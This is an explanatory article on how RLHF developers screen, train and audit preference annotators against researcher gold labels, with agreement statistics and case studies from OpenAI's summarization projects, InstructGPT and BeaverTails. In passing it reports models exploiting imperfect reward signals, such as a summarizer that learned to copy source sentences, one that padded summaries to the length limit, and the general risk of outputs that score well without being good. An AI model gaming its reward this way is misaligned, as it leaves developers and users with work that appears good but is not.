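# Screening, training and calibrating preference annotators against researcher judgments

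## Preference annotators, researcher gold labels and how agreement is measured

AI developers pay preference annotators to compare the outputs of language models. An annotator reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then marks which one is better. Developers use these choices to train a model towards the answers people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the choices shape the model, researchers often judge a sample of comparisons themselves, then hire, train and monitor annotators by how often they agree with the researchers' choices. This may give better data or only data closer to the researchers' own taste, depending in part on what an agreement rate can measure.

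### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The paper includes both models' answers to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the ball will bounce off. InstructGPT answered that nobody can predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the weight of the ball, and gave some likely outcomes, including the complete destruction of the pumpkin. An annotator who saw the two answers side by side would presumably pick InstructGPT's, and that choice would be one comparison.

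In practice the InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, which is economical, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a separate neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The training minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

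Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first output. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the output the annotator chose, and large when it scored the other output higher. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Lambert (2026), in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, traces the formula to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

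The reward model then scores answers in place of the annotators. The language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because a model optimized too hard against an imperfect scorer produces answers that score well without being good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that using two separate models lets researchers test the reward model on its own and train the language model on prompts that no human ever labelled. InstructGPT used 31,000 such prompts.

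It also means that any regularity in the annotators' choices, good or bad, can spread well beyond the comparisons they judged. For example, Ouyang and colleagues list the pumpkin answer among InstructGPT's simple mistakes because it hedges where a plain answer was available (the pumpkin very likely explodes). They suspect that their instruction to reward epistemic humility may have led annotators to favour hedging, and that the reward model learned this preference.

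### How developers collect preferences now

Lambert describes collecting preference data as the most opaque part of post-training. Laboratories buy comparisons from specialist vendors. A typical contract is worth around $500,000 and runs in batches. Buyers discard much of the first batches, while the two sides are still settling goals and method. Annotators work from detailed instructions that outsiders normally don't see. Very few developers of open models release their human preference data together with the method; Lambert's best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Developers also gather preferences from users, by showing two answers side by side in a product or counting thumbs up and down. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, they can build pairs without annotators by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one.

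*JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision for everything that a computer cannot check. Rubrics suit AI graders. In *Rubricon* (2026), for example, researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health prompts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored every answer against machine-generated rubrics. Experts wrote the rubrics for the test, in which the same AI grader scored answers to 500 further prompts. People play a larger part in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where researchers trained a model to write a new rubric for each request, with human preferences as the main reward signal and AI quality scores as an auxiliary one. General-purpose rubrics written by people were barely better than chance at predicting which of two reports people preferred,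 so the comparisons contained information that those rubrics had missed.

Human annotators therefore still matter, though more as the source of the standard than for applying it to every output. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. All ten said they had to choose between experts, crowdworkers and AI. Some said that AI annotators made fewer errors than people but that the errors were harder to explain. When the purpose is to find out what humans prefer, Harvey and colleagues count any AI label as a fault, because an AI is the wrong kind of annotator.

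### Gold labels and the stages of annotator management

A researcher gold label is the researchers' own answer to a comparison, which they use as the standard for annotators. Researchers write gold labels only for a sample of comparisons because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, a team that had the true answer for every item would not need annotation.

The sample is used at several points in an annotator's employment. The first is screening, a test that candidates take before they produce any training data. Those who pass go through onboarding, where they get instructions, practice items and answers to their questions. Calibration is feedback that shows annotators where their choices differ from the standard, so that later choices come closer to it. It usually begins during onboarding and can continue for as long as the work does. Auditing checks ordinary work during production, for instance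 by mixing in items with known answers or having a researcher redo some of the work. Depending on the results, an annotator may be given more calibration or removed from the project.

OpenAI followed most of this sequence for InstructGPT. It chose about 40 contractors partly by their agreement with the researchers, gave them an onboarding process and detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Careful selection and training of each annotator mattered because, to save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so there were no other judgments to offset a careless one.

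Relying on one set of gold labels throughout has an obvious weakness, which is that a fault in the set returns at every stage. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees stressed that gold labels must be representative of the concept the team wants to capture, since unrepresentative ones will miss the same problems every time. A mismatch between annotator and gold label is also ambiguous in itself. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of such mismatches:

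- error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions
- ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the case
- impossibility, where the item itself holds too little information
- subjectivity, where the answer depends on personal values or beliefs
- identity, where the annotator is not the kind of person (or not a person at all) whose judgment the team wanted

Retraining annotators is the natural remedy only when disagreement comes from annotator error, and managers do not always distinguish error from other causes. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which annotation managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely comes from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

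### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability. Suppose the alternative to the hedged answer in the pumpkin example had been one plain sentence saying that the pumpkin would burst. Ten annotators trained to reward humility might all choose the hedged answer. They would agree perfectly, but all ten would be wrong by the researchers' own later verdict. Further calibration to the same instructions could not reveal the problem, because the annotators would already agree.

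James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the items. Similarly, James says AI graders are often more consistent than people but may reproduce systematic biases.

Teams could also measure test-retest reliability, which is whether an annotator gives the same answer to the same item some weeks later. This would help to separate annotators with steady but unusual views from those who are guessing. Hardly anyone does this; Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and others, which found that 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check.

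### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who guess on a choice between two outputs will agree half the time, and on a choice among four options a quarter of the time. Raw agreement rates from tasks with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable. The simplest correction, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954, assumes that all k options are equally likely. With A for the observed agreement rate:

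corrected agreement = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. An agreement rate of 77% on two options becomes (0.77 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.54. A rate of 44% on four options becomes (0.44 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.25. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which comes to roughly 0.45.

James notes that researchers rarely use this coefficient, because real labels are seldom evenly spread. They usually use Cohen's kappa, which has the same form but calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. The difference is large when one label dominates. Passonneau and Carpenter (2013), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the example of a two-way task in which one category covers 95% of the items. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero,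 whereas the equal-options formula would give 0.80. Assuming even odds is reasonable for comparisons between two outputs shown in random order, and the equal-options formula needs only the published agreement rate. However, it overstates agreement beyond chance for a four-way choice in which most answers fall on one or two options.

### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

Agreement is easy to observe, but developers care about how often an annotator is right. A simple model connects the two. If two people are independently right with probabilities p and q on a two-way choice, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

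A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

*Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (Wu, Lawhern and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula, written in terms of error rates, for pairs of computer classifiers. Let p be the annotator's accuracy and q the accuracy of the gold labels.

| Annotator right | Gold label right | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
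| 80% | 100% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |

An observer can't distinguish the first row from the last, because the agreement rate is the same whether the annotator is fallible and the gold labels are perfect, or the reverse. Under this model, annotators also can't score higher than the gold labels' own accuracy, however good their judgment. Two equally able people who agree 77% of the time would each be right about 87% of the time or, since the formula is symmetrical, wrong about 87% of the time.

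All this rests on three assumptions, and each is doubtful for preference data. One is that a right answer exists, as it often does for a factual question. But two people may disagree about which of two poems about a goldfish is better (an example from Lambert) without either being wrong, and then p and q have no clear meaning.

The model also assumes that errors are independent. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time will, if independent, both be wrong on 4% of items and agree on 68%. If they always err on the same items, they agree on everything but are no more accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter found shared biases of this kind in their own data on word meanings, and warn that agreement then overstates accuracy. Even without independence, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy, provided that one being right does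 not make another less likely to be right. For two annotators who agree 77% of the time, the limit is 94%, and for a large group with the same pairwise rate it is about 88%. Their true accuracy could still be far lower.

Finally, the model treats all items as equally hard. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, instead assume that annotators always agree on easy items and choose at random on hard ones. Chance-corrected agreement then estimates the share of easy items. Under this model, 77% agreement means that people have a settled view on 54% of the comparisons and guess on the other 46%, and that half of those guesses match. Nearly a third of all the agreements would be luck. The two models lead to quite different conclusions about the data from the same 77% agreement, and most tasks probably fall somewhere between them.

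An annotator's error matters more for training when other annotators share it. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators who used the same underlying rule, and trained a simple model on their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35, because it averaged out their random errors and recovered the rule. A reward model trained on enough comparisons can also average out careless mistakes, but not a bias that all its annotators share, including one they acquired during calibration.

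## OpenAI's summarization projects of 2019 and 2020

OpenAI ran into a shared bias of this kind in 2019, in an early project to train language models on human comparisons. It bought the comparisons from the data vendor Scale AI and used some of them to train a summarization model. The annotators liked the model's summaries much more than the researchers did. In 2020 an overlapping team tried again with annotators it trained directly. The models from both projects are now of historical interest only, but OpenAI later used much of the 2020 method for InstructGPT. The team also measured how often annotators agreed with researchers in both projects, so the two can be compared.

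### Instructions and benchmark items in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, in one case in a positive and happy way and in the other with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized CNN and Daily Mail news articles or Reddit posts. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post under the label TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and these served as reference summaries. Annotators picked the best of four outputs for each prompt, which spreads the effort of reading a long text over several judgments.

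An earlier version of the project asked annotators for ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped this partly because they found it hard to tell good annotators from bad ones. Careful annotators could use the scale differently, and where most scores were 7 or 8, annotators could pass the filter with simple strategies. Scores also drifted during training as annotators got used to the model's changing outputs.

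Scale received short written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had judged. The instructions for Reddit posts didn't mention copying. They described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that includes information that isn't in the post.

Scale first taught the task to a small number of trusted workers, who then judged a large set of outputs. Items on which several of them agreed became benchmark items with known answers. Scale mixed these into its freelancers' work, an early use of hidden test questions in RLHF. It kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, varied the number of benchmark items accordingly, and removed people who did badly on them. Scale sometimes also checked quality against a small number of researcher gold labels, but freelancers mostly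 had to match the consensus of the trusted workers, who had learned the researchers' standard through Scale.

There was also very little time to check the annotators' work, because the researchers collected comparisons of the model's latest outputs during training and needed each answer within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run had ended.

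### Agreement in 2019

Five annotators answered 5% of all queries. After the project, the researchers took 100 of these queries for the positive-continuation task and 100 for the Reddit summaries, and two researchers answered each query. The table gives the share of queries on which two people picked the same one of four outputs, with chance-corrected figures in brackets.

| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
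|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 38 ± 2% (0.17) | 46 ± 2% (0.28) |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44 ± 5% (0.25) | 38 ± 5% (0.17) |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% (0.49) | 61 ± 5% (0.48) |

These numbers come from the appendix to Ziegler and colleagues' paper, which describes the check. The main text attributes the 38% and 46% to pairs of researchers and annotators, apparently by mistake.

The two tasks show different patterns. On positive continuations, annotators agreed with researchers slightly more than with one another. On Reddit summaries they agreed with one another more than with researchers. The gap of eight points is not large for a sample of this size, but the second pattern is odder than it looks. If errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, the chance-corrected agreement between two people is the product of their two accuracies,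 each corrected for chance in the same way. Write a for an annotator's corrected accuracy and r for a researcher's:

two annotators: a²  two researchers: r²  one of each: a × r = √(a² × r²)

Agreement between a researcher and an annotator should therefore fall between the other two figures. For positive continuations the formula gives √(0.17 × 0.49) = 0.29, or 47% before correction, and the researchers observed 44%. For Reddit summaries it gives √(0.28 × 0.48) = 0.37, or about 52%, but the researchers observed 38%, more than two standard errors lower. Careless annotators would have agreed little with anyone, including each other, so these annotators seem to have had something in common that the researchers did not share.

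### A model that learned to copy

The annotators' most likely bias was a preference for copied text. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the summarization models copied whole sentences from their source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The annotators preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. On both kinds of text, they preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source to the trained models.

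The researchers disagreed with these verdicts. They found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message, according to OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

The annotators were partly following their instructions, which penalized invented information but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked the accuracy of 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles from each model. The copying model got 26 and 29 right, while a version of GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries got 8 and 19 right, often confusing names or merging unrelated sentences. But accuracy alone does not explain why annotators also preferred copied sentences to human summaries that the researchers considered accurate. OpenAI suggests that annotators picked whichever summary copied because they wanted to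 work quickly.

Benchmark items are a weak defence against a habit like this. If the trusted workers also favoured copied sentences, copying would have been the right answer on many benchmark items, and a freelancer who judged as the researchers did could have failed the test. It isn't known whether this happened, but the only part of the procedure that would have prevented it was the occasional check against researcher gold labels.

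The continuation tasks gave much better results with far less data. With 5,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the trained model's positive continuations to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time, even though two annotators picked the same output on only 38% of queries. Apparently most of their disagreement was noise that the reward model could average out. Annotators agreed more often on summaries, and there were twelve times as many comparisons, but the model still learned something the researchers did not want.

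The 88% figure comes from the same pool of annotators who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this practice perilous because it cannot show that the annotators are judging the right thing. The researchers routinely judged outputs themselves to check a model's performance, but they were uneasy about publishing their own judgments as results and did so only for the accuracy counts.

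Annotators also had no quick way to raise an alarm. A programming error once reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever annotators liked least. Because the instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished. They later suggested letting any annotator halt training, just as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

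### How OpenAI trained its annotators in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the Reddit posts with larger models. They defined the goal as short summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and hired annotators because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. Accuracy in this project therefore meant something close to agreement with the researchers.

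OpenAI recruited about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which presumably made shortcuts less attractive. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, connects the new approach to the earlier one, in which annotators had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought average. The team also began sending out comparisons in large batches and retraining the models between batches, instead of collecting comparisons during training, which left time to check the work.

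The researchers started by doing many comparisons themselves. They had a few annotators do the same, discussed the disagreements, then drafted instructions for the larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The researchers set no firm rule for weighing these qualities against each other, and told annotators they would learn to do so through practice and feedback.

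One published example shows why a rule would be hard to write. In the original post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is about to shop for a wedding dress. She is afraid that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law, and she is also struggling to organize her bridal party. The first summary mentions both problems but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The second says only that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but omits much of the post. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second.

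OpenAI paid new annotators to train on a shared set of comparisons. After answering some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The training also served as screening, since OpenAI kept only those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers.

In ordinary work, annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. The researchers found that this revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The annotators then read the post and used a 9-point scale to record which summary they preferred and how confident they were.

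Most comparisons went to a single annotator, but other annotators also answered 10 to 20% of each person's questions. This overlap let the researchers roughly measure each annotator's quality and find disagreements to show annotators as feedback. The researchers also occasionally did the task themselves and compared their choices with each annotator's.

The researchers used these comparisons to set a confidence threshold for each annotator, so that answers above it should agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. For example, a cautious annotator might reach 80% with any answer slightly off the middle of the scale, while someone who is often confidently wrong might reach it only near the ends. The researchers then used the thresholds to choose comparisons for testing competing reward models.

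Annotators could ask questions and discuss difficult cases with each other in a chat room. The researchers held office hours and sometimes went through disagreements in one-on-one video calls. They kept good annotators for the whole project and dismissed those who performed worst. The training set took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

### Agreement in 2020

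For their main measurement of agreement, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs of summaries from one model, a baseline trained only on human-written summaries, because they had judged more of these than of any other kind. They excluded comparisons where either person expressed no preference. Annotators agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time, so a single researcher's choice was an uncertain standard. The difference between the two figures is within the margin of error, so it does not show that annotators matched researchers' judgments better than other researchers did.

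On the same kind of comparison, annotators agreed with one another about 69% of the time. They now agreed more with the researchers than with each other, the reverse of 2019. Corrected for chance, agreement between researchers on Reddit summaries was almost the same in both projects, at 0.48 and 0.46. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. If annotators and researchers made independent errors, the expected agreement between them, given the later figures of 0.46 and 0.37, would be only about 0.41 (71% before correcting for chance). The difference may be due to chance, or the three figures may come from comparisons of somewhat different difficulty.

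The comparison between the years is only approximate, because choosing between two summaries is a different task from choosing among four, and the summaries came from different models. More importantly, OpenAI changed the pay, instructions, schedule, selection and feedback together, and had no untrained group for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from annotators learning and how much from OpenAI keeping those who already judged as the researchers did.

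A later summarization project, in which researchers also checked annotators against their own choices during onboarding, found a similar pattern. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports that annotators agreed with the researchers 81% of the time and with each other 70% of the time.

Agreement depended heavily on the comparison. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons (two outputs of the same trained model) to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest (a baseline summary against a human-written one). Researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time on similar material, and about 95% of the time where they had discussed the comparisons together. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites research in which even expert judges of summaries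 needed mediation meetings before their ratings were reliable.

On the comparisons used to train the reward model, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73 ± 3% of the time and with one another 72% of the time. Where enough annotators had judged the same comparison, taking the majority choice of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

If annotators erred independently, majority voting should have raised agreement to about 78%. If they instead agreed on easy comparisons and guessed on hard ones, as in Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model, voting would not have helped, since the majority of three guesses is still a guess. The observed increase was much closer to the first case, so most of the disagreement was probably error that more judgments can remove. OpenAI still kept to one judgment for most comparisons, because collecting three for each would have meant a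 third as many comparisons for the same work.

Training on comparisons made GPT-2 copy far more in 2019, but in 2020 it slightly reduced the overlap between the larger main model's summaries and the Reddit posts, from 49% to 46%, measured in pairs of neighbouring words. Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, well below the 96% of 2019. The 2020 result is still better, because the annotators' judgments were now much closer to the researchers'.

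### Why removing weaker labels did not help

Stiennon and colleagues had agreement figures for each annotator and confidence ratings for each comparison, and they tried using these to clean their data. They report that this generally made the reward model less accurate. Comparisons below an annotator's confidence threshold were less useful than those above it, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing annotators who agreed less with the researchers did not help either. The paper gives no figures for these experiments, so the size of the effects is unclear.

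The result is less surprising given that an annotator who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time still picks their preferred summary almost twice as often as the other one. Random errors among that annotator's other choices will mostly average out. In the same project, each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so a filter that discards half the data has to improve the rest by enough to make up for that loss.

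Confidence also doesn't reliably show which judgments are careless. People are rightly less sure when two summaries are close in quality, so keeping only confident answers tends to leave the obvious comparisons and remove the close ones. A reward model needs close comparisons in its training data because much of what it later scores will be similar outputs from a single model.

These results do not show that screening is useless, because every annotator had passed the onboarding test and OpenAI had dismissed the weakest before the researchers tried to filter their data. The experiment compared decent annotators with better ones, so it does not show what would have happened with people who guessed or misunderstood the task. It suggests that a developer gains from keeping such people out but may gain little from a stricter pass mark, especially if that means fewer comparisons.

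The experiment also could not have revealed a shared bias, because the researchers measured the reward model's accuracy by how well it predicted annotators' choices on other comparisons.

The same agreement data may therefore be most useful for filtering test comparisons and giving annotators feedback. The researchers kept the confidence thresholds for the test comparisons they used to choose between reward models. Wrong answers in that set make it harder to tell two good models apart, so a smaller, cleaner set can be worth having. In training, they used disagreements mainly to give annotators feedback.

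### Drift, and annotators who turned out to be right

Annotators' standards can change over a long project, as new people join and experienced ones develop habits. To watch for this, the researchers included comparisons between summaries from their baseline model and human-written ones in most batches. Neither source was changing, so a shift in how often annotators preferred the baseline would have meant that their standards had moved. The rate stayed roughly constant. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because the rate can stay the same when two changes cancel out, or when annotators change their minds about something the two sources have in common. The check also has to start again whenever the baseline changes, and the project went through several baselines.

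The earlier disagreement recurred in 2020, when annotators judging news articles again preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, with average scores of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. This time the researchers sampled 143 cases and closely examined the 20 in which annotators had favoured the copied sentences by three points or more. They found the annotators' explanations sensible. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed that readers could see the headline, and ten included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators had been reasonable and that the human-written summaries were a doubtful standard.

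In 2019 OpenAI had cited a similar preference for summaries that copy the opening as evidence that annotators were judging the wrong thing. The later check covers only news articles and only the most lopsided cases, so it doesn't vindicate the 2019 annotators in general, and copying the opening of a Reddit post does make a poor summary. But at least some of the apparent annotator error came from the researchers' own mistaken expectations, which they discovered because annotators had written down their reasons.

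Stiennon and colleagues limit their use of researcher gold labels to tasks like summarization, arguing that what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward. When people may disagree about how a model should behave, they say, researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard, and developers should involve the groups that the technology affects.

Even after training, annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the model therefore wrote summaries as long as the limit allowed. Adjusting for length reduces its win rate against human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. Majority voting does not correct a shared preference and can even strengthen it. On pairs of summaries from the final model, single annotators chose the longer one 56% of the time, while the majority of a group chose it 80% of the time (±9 points).

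Wu, Ouyang and colleagues continued the method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), with many of the same annotators. A second annotator often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work. To address length, the researchers told annotators to judge how well each summary used its space, and after that length had no significant effect on the ratings.

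## Entry tests and pass marks in InstructGPT and BeaverTails

OpenAI's summarization annotators mostly judged one kind of text, but for InstructGPT the company needed people who could judge almost anything customers asked a model to write, including requests on controversial or upsetting subjects. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested candidates from Upwork and Scale AI before any of them produced training data. They wanted people who would notice potentially harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

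### InstructGPT's four criteria

The researchers assessed candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive prompts and outputs, meaning any that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own labels.
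- Candidates wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on both flagging and comparisons, and an average writing score of 6 out of 7. These were soft cutoffs, so people who fell slightly short could still be selected. The self-assessment had no right answers, and the final choice was partly subjective, though the researchers made it on anonymized data. They selected about 40 people.

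OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas. It could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates to assess their own knowledge instead. Unlike the agreement scores, this self-assessment could identify candidates who might be valuable because they knew something that neither the rest of the team nor the researchers knew. The flagging test could work against these candidates, because someone who flagged an insult that the researchers had missed would lose a point.

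For comparisons, 75% was a demanding mark, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time in the 2020 summarization project. The same mark is harder to interpret for flagging, because its difficulty depends on the share of test items that were sensitive. Annotators later marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. On a test with that mix, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 93%. The researchers presumably used a much larger share of sensitive items, but they don't report the share, the length of the test or how many candidates failed.

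OpenAI also revised its instructions after the screening test, as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. It had selected annotators partly for noticing harm, but while collecting training data it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when comparing outputs. It reversed that order for the final evaluations. A screening score may therefore be a poor guide to agreement under later instructions. Screening also did not clearly make annotators more consistent, since an unscreened comparison group agreed with one another slightly more often.

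### How BeaverTails tested people and then their work

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University set a much higher pass mark for *BeaverTails*, a dataset for training models to be both helpful and safe. They had the language model Alpaca-7B answer provocative questions, such as how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Annotators labelled each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe. They also ranked the answers to each question twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has about 334,000 safety labels, 362,000 helpfulness comparisons and 362,000 harmlessness comparisons.

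The researchers hired the annotators through a company called AIJet Data. AIJet selected 70 of roughly 200 people, all of whom had passed China's College English Test and matched the research team's answers on at least 90% of an entry test. The 70 annotators worked full time for an estimated $7 to $9 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage. The researchers paid AIJet more than the market rate so that it could prioritize qualifications.

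AIJet's quality team inspected each finished batch and passed it to the researchers, who sampled at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample, and two of them had to inspect a batch before they could reject it. Ji and colleagues say they didn't require 100% agreement because it was unrealistic, would have prevented AIJet from making a profit, and might have added more of the researchers' own biases to the data.

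For the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch, and AIJet urgently asked for face-to-face meetings. In April and May, AIJet's staff brought annotators' questions to the researchers almost daily. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

The early figures are striking because everyone who produced them had passed the 90% test. They are unlikely to have passed by luck. If the test had 20 items, someone who agreed with the researchers 65% of the time would have got 18 or more right only about 1% of the time, yet AIJet took on about a third of the pool. More likely, the test items were easier than the ordinary work or of a different kind, in which case the high pass mark was a poor guide to how well people would do that work.

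Ji and colleagues attribute much of the later improvement to a change in how the annotators worked. At first, each annotator judged whether answers were safe and ranked them in a single pass. The annotators and researchers disagreed about what made an answer to a harmful question harmless, especially about whether a factual mistake counted as harm and how a model should handle subjects such as gun control or marijuana legalization. Many of the rankings were unusable because the safety labels they were based on were wrong.

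The researchers then split the work into two stages. In the first, annotators checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. In the second, annotators saw these labels and ranked the answers. Ji and colleagues say this change increased agreement by about 15%, but don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase, which would be about 10 points. Agreement rose by roughly 25 points in all, so the change would account for between two-fifths and three-fifths of the improvement. Practice, rejected batches and frequent contact probably contributed the rest, but nobody can separate these effects without a comparison group.

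### Why a safety label can bear a higher pass mark

The BeaverTails annotators agreed with one another on 81.7% of safety labels, but on only 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. Corrected for the 50% agreement expected by chance with two options, these figures are 0.63, 0.25 and 0.22. The same people, working for the same researchers, were therefore far more consistent when labelling safety than when ranking responses for helpfulness or harmlessness.

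This limits what the 90% acceptance rule can have meant. If two annotators each match the standard on 90% of items, they must agree with each other on at least 80%, because they can only differ where at least one of them departs from the standard. Agreement on the safety labels meets this minimum. If the annotators made independent errors, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, almost exactly what Ji and colleagues observed.

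The rankings don't meet the 90% rule. Annotators who agree with one another on 62% of comparisons can match any single set of answers at most about 81% of the time on average. Either the rule applied mainly to safety labels, or the researchers accepted rankings that they found reasonable but would not have made themselves. The second is quite possible, since checking someone's answer is different from judging the item without seeing that answer.

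Safety labels are easier to agree on because the researchers can settle many disputed cases in advance with a written rule. Their instructions required annotators to mark as safe an answer that confused the events of January 6, 2021 with an election in Ukraine, because the mistake did not concern personal safety, law or morality. An answer saying it is fine to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt was unsafe, because someone might act on it. An annotator might reasonably have thought the false political account was harmful too, but could still apply the rule.

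It is much harder to write such rules for overall preference. One answer may be more accurate and the other clearer or more complete, and the better choice depends on how much each difference matters in that case. In its guidelines, BeaverTails advised annotators to favour the more specific, persuasive and credible of two similarly helpful answers, but these qualities can conflict. It told them to use their best judgment when answers were hard to tell apart on safety. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT annotators much the same advice about trade-offs.

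A developer can therefore require a score of 90% on a well-defined category, but the same pass mark for preferences would often be higher than the rate at which researchers agree with each other. Candidates could still reach it if the researchers kept only comparisons with an obvious answer, as they might for a test of basic attention. Such a test would not show how well a candidate handles close comparisons.

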